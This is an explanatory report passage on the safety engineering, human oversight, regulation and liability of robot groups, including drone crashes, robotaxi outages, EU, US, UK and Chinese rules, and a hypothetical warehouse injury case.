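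Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in December 2024 during tests of a software upgrade at the company's Oregon range, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. One drone cut power to its six propellers 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground, and four minutes later the other did the same at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update.

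Testing the update on a closed range limited the damage to two drones. But a trial should also stop automatically after the first unexplained failure, and four minutes would have been enough time to stop this one.

Staging an update is harder in groups that work closely together, because some robots run the old version while others run the new one. If the old version passes oncoming robots on the left and the new version passes them on the right, robots running different versions get in each other's way, even though each version works well on its own. The company has to test the two versions together or update one separate area at a time.

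Ordinary instructions can have a similar limit. A coordinator might block any command from moving more than 50 of 1,000 robots until those 50 have carried it out without trouble. This slows down legitimate changes, and it doesn't suit a drone show, where all the drones need the same plan. A drone show needs a full simulation and a second person's check instead.

### Stopping the whole group

At 9:49 a.m. on 1 October 2025, an Amazon delivery drone hit a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and a second drone hit the same crane at about 9:58, according to the NTSB (2025). The crane operator had stopped work and was looking into the first collision when the second happened, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Nobody was hurt. Amazon then paused deliveries in the area and announced that they would resume two days after the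 collisions, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

Although the fleet's drones were not working on a joint task, a group rule could still have helped. When the first drone stopped reporting, the coordinator could have held all take-offs and kept other drones away from its last known position. FLYING gives the MK30 a top speed of 73 miles per hour and a service radius of about 7.5 miles. At that speed, it could cover the radius in just over six minutes. If the second drone was on its way out to a customer, it had probably not yet taken off when the first one hit the crane. If it was on its way back, it would have needed a new route. Some holds would be false alarms caused by radio faults, but a few minutes on the ground would do little harm.

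A stop command for a group of robots is harder to design than an emergency button on one machine. Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says in Foley Hoag's *Conversations With The Industry* (2026) that the old "big red button" model reaches its limits once robots move around a building with less direct supervision. Robots carrying a load together should put it down before they stop, and robots in a doorway should move out of the way first. The stop command should therefore send each robot to its nearest safe state, and a separate command should halt the robots immediately when someone is in danger.

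Two of the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected are that a failed robot enters a safe mode and that a human authorises restarts after failures. For a group, that person should release a few robots at a time, in case the cause of the failure remains.

A stop command can't reach the robots over a connection that has failed. If two communication links are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But two links that share a mast or a power supply can fail together, for example in a blackout. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, give a similar example from nuclear power, where very low failure rates require emergency generators of different designs because identical ones may share a fault.

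Designers can also make robots stop whenever they lose the signal to continue. Stopping then doesn't depend on a command getting through, but every network failure stops many robots at once, as may have happened in Wuhan. A better compromise is to let each robot finish a short, already approved movement to a safe place, using only its own sensors and a stored map.

### When stopping is dangerous

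A minimal risk condition is the least dangerous state a robot can reach in the circumstances, which may still be very dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre shouldn't be called "minimal risk" if it ignores the vehicle's surroundings.

On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane obstructs fast traffic. Kröger and Brettin consider the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop, though sometimes a car should continue to the next exit. To reach either, it needs enough power, steering and sensing after a fault. Before it rejoins traffic, the car or a remote worker must check whether it is fit to drive. This is hard to decide because a faulty car may swerve or lose its connection halfway to the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin even suggest that a car should not drive in places where its emergency manoeuvre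 would leave it at unacceptable risk.

Their analysis rests on expert judgement. They listed nearly 30 reasons for an emergency stop and worked through five of them in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. They considered only private cars, but warn that a hard shoulder may not have room for several fleet vehicles at once. If each car needs 10 metres, 100 cars need a kilometre. Each car in a fleet should therefore be given its own stopping place before it loses contact.

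A drone can't simply shut off its motors in flight, because it would fall. From 66 metres, ignoring air resistance, it would hit the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 80 miles per hour. According to FLYING, the MK30 drone should instead switch to vertical flight, scan the ground and land in a clear spot. It did so in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable, and nobody was hurt. Landing this way requires spare battery power and working sensors. Drones in a group also need different landing spots and heights, or they may collide on the way down.

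The Oregon crashes show why the safe landing must not depend on a single sensor reading. Claims Journal reports that faulty lidar (laser distance) readings caused the drones' software to register a landing. Amazon's previous model had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. Futurism's *Droning On* suggests that keeping them could easily have prevented the crashes, but Amazon called it irresponsible to assume so. Bloomberg reported that rain had disrupted the sensors, but FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Whatever caused the faulty readings, a drone at 66 metres should not be able to switch off its propellers without independent confirmation that it is on the ground.

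Beside a fire engine, a stationary robot may be exactly the problem. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected publicly reported cases in which stopping caused trouble:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.
- In 2024, several robotaxis in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as their designers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
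- In 2025, a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine.
- In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting that killed three people.

They want vehicles to recognise police officers and firefighters, understand their gestures and spoken instructions, keep a path clear, and get help from remote staff when the vehicles can't manage alone. In one of their cases, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit, so the vehicle must also check that nobody is underneath or beside it before moving.

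A vehicle that obeys gestures must be able to tell a firefighter from someone else in a reflective jacket. A hotline could confirm who is giving the order, but callers may have to wait too long, as in the San Francisco blackout. A method that works on the spot, such as a device that emergency crews carry, would be better. The collection shows that designers can't assume a vehicle is safe once it has stopped. It doesn't show how often stopping causes harm, because nobody reports the times when stopping prevented a crash.

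### Reconstructing a group decision

When an accident involves a single robot, investigators can often start with that robot's log. In a group, a message that another robot sent a minute earlier may have caused the accident, so investigators need records from the whole group, regardless of what the law requires.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Times from synchronised clocks | The order of events on different robots |
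| Versions of software, maps and settings | Whether all robots were following the same rules and plan |
| Messages sent and received | What information each robot had when it acted |
| Planner commands and overrides | Whether the planner or the safety controller was in charge |
| Human inputs and what was on the screen | What a supervisor could see, what they decided and when |

Differences between robots' clocks are easy to overlook, and they can make the wrong robot seem at fault. Suppose two robots collide in an aisle where the first to enter has priority. Robot A's log shows it entering at exactly 10:00:00, and robot B's log shows B entering 0.3 seconds later, so B seems to be at fault. If B's clock was half a second ahead of A's, B actually entered 0.2 seconds before A.

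A record of sent messages is not enough either. In Orlando, a log of the crew's commands alone would not show that two drones never received the corrected centre. In the Austin school bus case, investigators know what the assistant answered, but they would also need the images on the assistant's screen to explain the mistake.

The robots should send copies of these records elsewhere while they work, because a fire can destroy a robot and its log together. Messages and commands take up little space, but video takes up far more, so a company might keep only the footage from the minutes before and after an unusual event.

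### One accountable agent per robot

Complete logs can still be confusing if several programs inside a robot make decisions and deal directly with programs inside other robots. Qin and colleagues propose treating each robot as a single agent in its dealings with the rest of the group, even if it contains many programs. The log then attributes a decision to "robot B" rather than to B's planning or communication program. For each event, the log should identify which robot made the request, which one carried it out, and who dealt with any problem the robots passed on.

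Qin and colleagues compared this design with a central coordinator and with robots that each contain four separate agents. They ran each design 100 times in a simulation with four robots.

| | One agent per robot | Central coordinator | Four agents per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Events with full attribution | 98% | 84% | 53% |
| Runs that needed a human | 14% | 32% | 19% |
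| Time to reassign a task or pass on the problem | 3.0 s | 2.1 s | 5.2 s |

With four robots, the proposed approach made decisions easier to trace but completed no more tasks than the central coordinator. With 16 robots, it completed 88% of tasks, compared with 81% for the coordinator.

Some of the advantage in traceability follows from how Qin and colleagues measured it. In one of their measures, a decision counts as traceable only if the log lists the robot or person they consider responsible. In their worked example, seven of ten decisions are logged as the central coordinator's, and all seven count as failures. But if a coordinator chose which robot should go, the log is correct to list the coordinator. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the very large differences on such measures are built into the designs. The abstract also overstates the effect size for containing failures, giving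 it as 4.88. The detailed results give 1.44 and 0.48 for that measure and 4.88 for a different one.

The simulation tested rules for requests and permissions, but did not include physical movement or lost messages. Qin and colleagues built both competing designs themselves, which they call the most important limitation, and they ask for independent tests.

The design still has one shared point of failure, the register of the robots' abilities. Each robot can continue alone if the fleet's shared services fail, but when Qin and colleagues removed the register, the share of completed tasks fell from 95% to 46%. Robots that can no longer look up one another's abilities may stay safe, but much of their joint work stops.

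Qin and colleagues accept that the design doesn't suit every group. Emergencies may need one commander who can redirect all the robots at once, and swarms are outside its scope because their behaviour arises without explicit requests. The design also fits poorly when two robots carry a heavy object together. They must adjust their grips within milliseconds, too quickly for one to send a request and wait for the other to accept it. If they drop the object, investigators could identify both robots from a log of requests, but would need force measurements from both grippers to find out which one slipped first.

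## What does the law require of those who run robot groups?

Synchronised logs, staged updates and a safe way to stop a whole group cost money, so a company may leave them out unless the law requires them. Product rules apply before a machine goes on sale and bind mainly its maker, while permits bind the company that runs the machines, and a regulator can withdraw them. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with a single machine or vehicle in mind, and it is often unclear whether anyone has to assess the group as a whole.

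### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider, which is the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
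- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The deployer, usually the operating company, has a separate duty under Article 26 to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover most of what a supervisor needs, but little about how much time the supervisor has for each robot. Oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but neither article limits how many robots one person may supervise. A provider could supply an excellent override, and the deployer could still make one person responsible for using it across 400 robots. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but would have no numerical limit to cite.

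Article 14 suits robot groups in one way, because it applies to the AI system and not to the individual robot. The provider of a high-risk coordinator would have to make the whole coordinator interruptible, which is close to requiring a group stop command. However, many coordinators will not count as high-risk.

### When a coordinator counts as high-risk

A coordinator can become high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that EU product law requires an independent body to assess. A safety component is one that serves a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. For machinery, the independent assessment applies to safety functions that rely on "self-evolving" machine learning. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before it goes on sale.

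A coordinator can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them allocating work to employees according to their behaviour or personal traits. Applied to a warehouse, the rules probably work out like this:

| What the coordinator does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Shortens the routes of robots that have their own collision protection | Not high-risk |
| Uses machine learning to keep robots away from people | High-risk, as a safety component |
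| Gives human pickers their tasks according to how fast each has worked | High-risk, under Annex III |

The first row is the least certain. A collision like the one at Ocado's Erith warehouse can start a fire, so a coordinator that only plans routes might still endanger people. The amended Act makes it easier to classify such software as harmless because, according to the European Parliament's summary, the new definition of a safety component includes only AI systems likely to have a negative impact. A supplier will argue that its route planner is unlikely to have one.

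Conventional software can also fall outside the Act. A coordinator that uses only the Hungarian method may not meet the legal definition of AI, although a mistake in its task list could affect just as many robots.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Systems on the market before the new dates have a grace period. The Omnibus also clarifies who benefits from the grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

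The more important change for robots is that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's two lists of product laws. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. Only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to products in Section B, as the law firm SRD explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, describes the move as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

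According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace safety in Europe, a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine under machinery law. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk AI requirements into machinery law through a delegated act, a detailed rule it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. Those requirements are due to apply from 2 August 2028.

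A single assessment makes sense, because the danger from a coordinator depends on the weight, speed and brakes of the robots it directs. But Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the robots discussed here. Cars and drones were already in Section B, and machinery has now been added. In a warehouse, Article 14 may directly govern the software that assigns employees to aisles, but not the software that keeps robots from hitting employees. How much oversight the collision-avoidance software needs will depend on what the Commission writes.

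### The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

Machinery law already provides for a supervisor role. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive based on the assumption that every mobile machine had a driver or operator responsible for its movement. The new rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

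The manufacturer has the main duty. An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles near it, or both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, says this person can stop and restart the machine. The person can also command it to move to a safe position, but the function does not allow remote driving.

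The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the information they receive must show completely and accurately where the machine is and how it is working, and must include warnings of dangers that need a response. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

These requirements are strong for one machine, but a person supervising 200 machines can be overwhelmed even if every machine meets them. If each robot sends one alert an hour, the supervisor receives one every 18 seconds. Accurate information about each robot may also not reveal that four of them are in a deadlock. The European Union has set no maximum number of machines per supervisor.

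The regulation can nevertheless apply to a group, because its definition of machinery includes an assembly of machines arranged and controlled to function as a whole. Robots under one coordinator could fit that description. Whoever creates the assembly then has a manufacturer's duties for all of it, including a risk assessment. Stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if letting it run would be dangerous.

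This can make a company a manufacturer even if it has never built a robot. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, advises users to do at least a new risk analysis before they add another type of machine. If the analysis finds new or greater hazards for the overall system, the user becomes the manufacturer of that system. A warehouse operator that connects a second supplier's robots to its coordinator could become a manufacturer without realising it.

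The regulation also requires some of the records that investigators need. Machines must log new versions of their safety software, and software that performs safety functions must record data about its decisions. But these duties concern safety software, so they may not cover an ordinary message about which robot won a task.

### California's rules for remote staff

Robotaxi companies in California need permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether their driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. A company must maintain a communication link with its cars, train its remote staff and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars.

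Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, added duties that apply from July 2026. Each company must have a staffed emergency hotline, and each driverless car must have a device that lets people at the scene speak to remote staff. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message that marks an area as closed. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

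The message about closed areas is one of the few legal requirements designed for a whole fleet. It would have helped near the substation fire in San Francisco, where a stopped Waymo car got in the crews' way, but it would help less in an outage like the one in Wuhan if the company could no longer reach its cars.

The DMV's 2026 regulations also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The time limit is a better rule than a fixed number of cars per assistant because it measures the service people receive, although a prompt answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move. If ten officials called at once and each call took five minutes, a hotline with two workers would answer the last two calls after 20 minutes. To meet the limit, the company would need many more people on call than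 it uses on an ordinary day.

Permits also let the DMV restrict a whole fleet. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway trips in all its markets. It had already suspended some of them voluntarily in May because of how its cars handled construction sites. A freeway ban removes the hazard from every car at once and leaves the rest of the service running, so it is more proportionate than taking every car off the road.

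### Cruise and the missing part of the video

The best-known use of these permit powers involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, one of its driverless cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet there while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

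Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video only up to the car's first stop and did not mention the second movement, which the DMV learned about from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that connection problems might have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

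On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service across the United States. In November, it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

The DMV could act within about three weeks because it did not have to win a court case first. It also treated one car's behaviour as evidence about the fleet, which was reasonable because the cars shared the software that had made that car pull over.

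Cruise also faced penalties for breaching its disclosure duties. It later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 fine in a criminal case over a false report to federal investigators. The state's Public Utilities Commission imposed a further $112,500 penalty. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing permission to operate, and the trust needed to regain it, threatened Cruise far more than the fines did.

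But a permit system relies heavily on information from the permit holder. The DMV might have acted sooner if it had known about the dragging on the first day, and it might not have acted at all if no other agency had told it.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for how a car drives itself. If nobody in the car is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, including detecting and responding to problems. One company may hold both roles.

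An operator's licence is a natural place for rules about the group. For example, regulations under the Act could require the operator to show that it has enough remote staff to handle a citywide power cut. The Act itself sets no staffing ratio, and much will depend on these regulations. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to introduce permits for smaller passenger services before then.

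The Act also addresses the kind of failure that occurred at Cruise by making it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. The senior person the company names as responsible for that information can also be criminally liable. The offence is more serious if the missing information concerns a danger that later contributes to a death or serious injury. Independent inspectors can also investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. This could help when several companies contribute to a failure, because each would have less reason to blame the others.

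The Act's safety principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark works for a car crossing a junction, but it is harder to apply to 100 cars that stop when they lose contact with a server, because no human driver causes 100 others to stop.

### China's response to the Wuhan outage

China reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, cites people familiar with the matter. They said the suspension barred companies from adding robotaxis, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities, and that Baidu's service in Wuhan had also stopped during the investigation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and three ministries did not respond to its questions, according to The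 Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

The suspension is likely, but officials have confirmed only a related measure. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a meeting on 14 April at which three ministries ordered a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and correction. The later Bloomberg story in The Straits Times supports the report of a suspension with details about which permits came first, including one for the company Momenta to run trials in Shenzhen, but it also relies on unnamed sources.

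If the reports are accurate, regulators treated one company's outage as a possible industry-wide problem. Other companies could keep running their existing cars, so the measure limited growth without stranding current passengers. It also gave cities time to look for similar weaknesses. But without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell whether the review found the fault behind the outage or whether other fleets share it.

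China has since adopted its first mandatory national safety standard for self-driving cars, GB 44721-2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers remote assistance as well as driving, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). At automation level L3, a car needs a person ready to take over, while at L4 it handles all driving within set conditions.

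According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, regulators will check compliance by assessing the carmaker's capabilities, reviewing its safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough) and running tests to confirm it. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human and meet requirements for when and how to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

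This is more thorough than a road test alone because a safety case can include failures too rare to appear during testing. But the duties fall mainly on vehicle manufacturers, and the standard mainly covers the vehicle. A car that stops correctly after losing its connection could pass, even if 100 cars stopping at once would block a ring road. Regulators would need to ask about simultaneous stops when they review the safety case or allow a company to add cars.

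### One person and many drones

The FAA's existing rules for small drones, known as Part 107, prohibit one person from flying more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Drone shows such as the one in Orlando rely on these waivers. Large delivery services work under other FAA approvals and exemptions.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general framework for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. At the beginning of December 2026, it had still not published the final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline as 7 December and reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. An official at the US transport department said in July that the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Details may still change before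 the final text appears.

The proposal would move much of the responsibility from individual pilots to the operating company. The company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and human flight coordinators would oversee the flights. One person could oversee several aircraft, and the proposal would not set a single ratio of people to aircraft for all kinds of drones.

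It does limit fleet size. A company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could have up to 100 active delivery drones. A company with a certificate could have more, but would face closer FAA oversight. The limit applies to the company's active fleet, not to the number of drones per person. A company with 100 drones would meet it with ten flight coordinators and might meet it with two.

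A related proposal, Part 146, is unusual in that it would directly regulate some coordination software. Companies that provide drones with traffic data would need FAA certification, including for services that keep planned flight paths apart. The EU already certifies similar providers for designated airspace called U-space. Because drones from competing companies share airspace, regulators could not leave each company to treat the others' drones as moving obstacles.

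This kind of service compares flight plans but does not check every decision within a company's fleet. Keeping Amazon's drones away from Zipline's would not by itself prevent two Amazon drones from hitting the same crane.

### Standards for warehouses and factories

Workplaces rely heavily on technical standards, which are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. But a manufacturer that follows a standard formally recognised by the EU can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

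ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many of the mobile robots in warehouses. It sets requirements for braking, controlling speed, detecting people and preparing the site. In one test, a truck must detect an upright cylinder 70 millimetres wide and 400 millimetres high, roughly the size of a person's lower leg. Because a truck that is safe in an open hall can crush someone against a shelf in a narrow aisle, the standard requires clearance beside the route, or extra precautions where there isn't enough room.

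A truck that meets this standard should stop for a person even if the coordinator sends it down the wrong aisle. But the detection tests cannot show whether 300 trucks would deadlock in front of a fire exit.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, mainly robot arms. Its first part is for robot makers, and its second is for the integrators who combine robots with tools, fences and other equipment. Integrators must assess the whole installation, so four welding arms in one cell need a joint assessment of their shared space and stop controls. The 2025 edition also sets requirements for robots that work close to people and for cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard is a useful model for robot groups, although far fewer situations can arise in a cell with four fixed arms than in a building with hundreds of mobile robots. The American standard R15.08 takes a similar approach to industrial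 mobile robots, with a separate part for integration at the site.

Standards for mixed fleets instead cover communication. VDA 5050, developed by German industry associations, defines the messages between a coordinator and vehicles from different makers. The coordinator sends a route as a series of points and connections but releases only the first part. A vehicle that loses contact can finish the released part and then has to wait. This prevents it from following an old plan across the entire building, but the coordinator can still release a bad route in valid messages. The MassRobotics interoperability standard lets robots from different makers share information such as their position and status, but it doesn't certify the traffic plan either.

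None of these workplace standards provides a general test of the coordinator and the full group together that covers deadlock, lost messages, bad instructions and overloaded supervisors. An integrator can assess these hazards for a particular site, but would have to design much of the test.

Newer standards focus more on the people who assist driverless vehicles remotely. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025) sets performance requirements and test procedures for remote support of low-speed driverless vehicles on fixed routes, including both giving information and temporarily driving the vehicle. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants for robotaxis and similar vehicles.

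### Where the rules leave gaps

| Regime | Who holds the duty | Unit of assessment | Human role | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, with related duties for the deployer | AI system, possibly a whole coordinator | Understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; AI rules for machinery due from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer, or whoever creates an assembly | Machine or assembly | Receive alerts, stop and restart | 20 January 2027 |
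| California | Permit holder | Cars and the company's service | Trained remote staff and a hotline | Now |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised entity and licensed operator | Vehicle and operator | Detect and respond to problems | Full system planned for late 2027 |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Mainly the carmaker | Driving system and carmaker's processes | Depends on automation level; covers remote assistance | 1 July 2027 |
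| FAA, proposed Part 108 | Operating company and drone maker | Aircraft and company | Flight coordinators | Not final in early December 2026 |
| ISO 3691-4 and ISO 10218 | Maker and integrator | Truck and site, or robot and cell | Varies with the installation | Now, generally voluntary |

The law's widest gap is for robot groups that nobody has formally combined. The hospital whose delivery and cleaning robots blocked each other at the lift may have bought two compliant systems. If it only uses them in the same building, they may not count as one assembly, so neither supplier would have to assess the other's robots. The hospital still has a general duty as an employer to assess dangers to its staff, but it may lack the expertise and access to the coordinators' software to do so. A contract could require the suppliers to test their systems together before the robots start work.

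Reporting rules also don't cover some group failures. NHTSA's standing order requires reports of certain crashes, so 100 cars that stop without a collision would not trigger it. California's newer DMV rules also cover immobilised vehicles, which makes shared faults easier to detect. A useful report would give the time of each stop and the software version.

The rules also rarely require proof that supervision works under pressure. Before letting a company add cars, a regulator could order a drill in which much of the fleet sends simulated requests at once, some connections fail and emergency officials call the hotline. The regulator could measure how long each car and caller waits. The imaginary robotaxi company with 3,000 cars and 70 supervisors would fail this drill within minutes.

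## Who has to pay when a robot group injures someone?

A regulator can suspend a company's permit after an accident, but the money for the injured person's medical bills and lost wages comes from workers' compensation schemes, insurance and civil claims. To win most civil claims, the injured person must show that a particular company was careless or that a particular product was defective. This is difficult when several machines caused the injury by reacting to one another.

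### An accident in a warehouse

Suppose an operating company runs a warehouse with robots from two makers, A and B. A third firm supplies the coordinator, which it installed at the site and updates over the internet. One supervisor watches 40 robots.

The coordinator used to decide which robot went first when two met at a crossing, but an overnight update leaves this to the robots to save time. The next morning, one robot from each maker reaches the same crossing. Both makers have programmed their robots to give way to other makers' vehicles, so both robots stop and wait. The coordinator detects the blockage and sends a third robot, also built by A, down a side aisle. The operating company's map marks this aisle as open to robots, although employees sometimes collect goods there by hand.

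The supervisor receives an alert about the new route. Ten seconds later, a worker steps out from behind a stack of pallets, 80 centimetres in front of the third robot. The robot detects her and brakes at once, but with its load it needs more than a metre to stop. It hits her and breaks her hip. Her medical costs, lost income and other losses come to 300,000 euros.

The robot would not have hit her if either robot had gone first, the update had come a day later, the map had shown the aisle as closed or the supervisor had pressed stop. Investigators who can match the logs from all three suppliers could show this fairly easily, but it is much harder to show that any one of these choices was wrong.

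### What the employer owes

In the United States and Germany, the worker would usually turn first to workers' compensation, which is insurance that employers pay for. She only has to show that she was hurt at work, not which machine or person was to blame. In exchange, the insurance pays less than a court might award. In many US states, it replaces about two-thirds of lost wages and pays nothing for pain and suffering. The worker also usually loses the right to sue her employer and colleagues, unless they hurt her deliberately or another narrow exception applies.

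If the scheme covers 180,000 euros of her loss, she can recover the other 120,000 only from the robot makers or the coordinator supplier. The scheme can often also reclaim its payments from them. Most of the difficult legal arguments about this accident would therefore concern these suppliers, even if the operating company made the worst mistake.

In England, an injured employee can sue her employer, which must carry insurance for such claims. One route is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for its staff's carelessness at work. The employee would have to show that the supervisor was less careful than a reasonable supervisor would have been in the same position.

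Suppose the supervisor had ten seconds to prevent the accident, and needed four to open the robot's camera view, three to understand the scene and one to press stop. She could have prevented it only by dropping everything else at once. If each of her 40 robots sends four alerts an hour, she gets one about every 22 seconds, and nearly all are harmless. A court would probably not call her careless for finishing the previous alert first, but it might well call the company careless for giving one person so many.

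The worker can also bring a claim against the employer that doesn't depend on the supervisor. An employer has a "non-delegable" duty to provide a safe system of work, so it remains responsible even if it hires someone else to do the job. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* gives the example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic software. The trust could be liable for a fault in the software even if it took all reasonable steps to protect the patient.

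A 1969 statute also helps the worker. If defective equipment injures an employee and the defect is someone else's fault, the law treats the employer as negligent too. The robots are clearly equipment, but a coordinator running on a distant server may not be.

### Negligence by the suppliers

To win a negligence claim against a supplier, the worker must show that the supplier owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused her injury. Companies whose machines move among people generally owe those people a duty of care, so the dispute would be about whether the supplier was careful enough.

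| Company | What the worker could argue | The likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator supplier | It changed a safety-related rule throughout the building without testing both makers' robots together | The operating company's map allowed the route |
| Maker A | It should have expected other makers' robots to give way too | Giving way is cautious, and the third robot braked correctly |
| Maker B | The same argument about giving way | Its robot was standing still in another aisle |
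| Operating company | It left a hand-picking aisle open to robots and overloaded its supervisor | The supplier never warned it that the update would cause detours |

The case against the coordinator supplier is the strongest of the four, because the supplier knew which robots were in the building and could have tested the update at one crossing first. A breach of a safety regulation would also be evidence of carelessness.

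English courts have little experience with such cases, but they now have guidance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on harm from AI on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers unintended harm, and its main conclusion is that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most cases, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

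The statement is not binding, but a court would probably take it seriously because English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*).

One of its conclusions, as reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what the system does on its own. In the warehouse, the coordinator chose the third robot's route without human input, which makes the coordinator's supplier more likely to be liable. If the supplier had built the coordinator on a general-purpose language model, the model's developer would probably not have to pay. Legal IT Insider notes that such developers will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee.

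The final statement also discusses "material contribution", which can help when several causes combine and nobody can separate their effects. A claimant may then only have to show that a company's carelessness contributed substantially to the harm. The worker's main problem remains, because she must still prove that the company was careless.

### Strict liability for defective products

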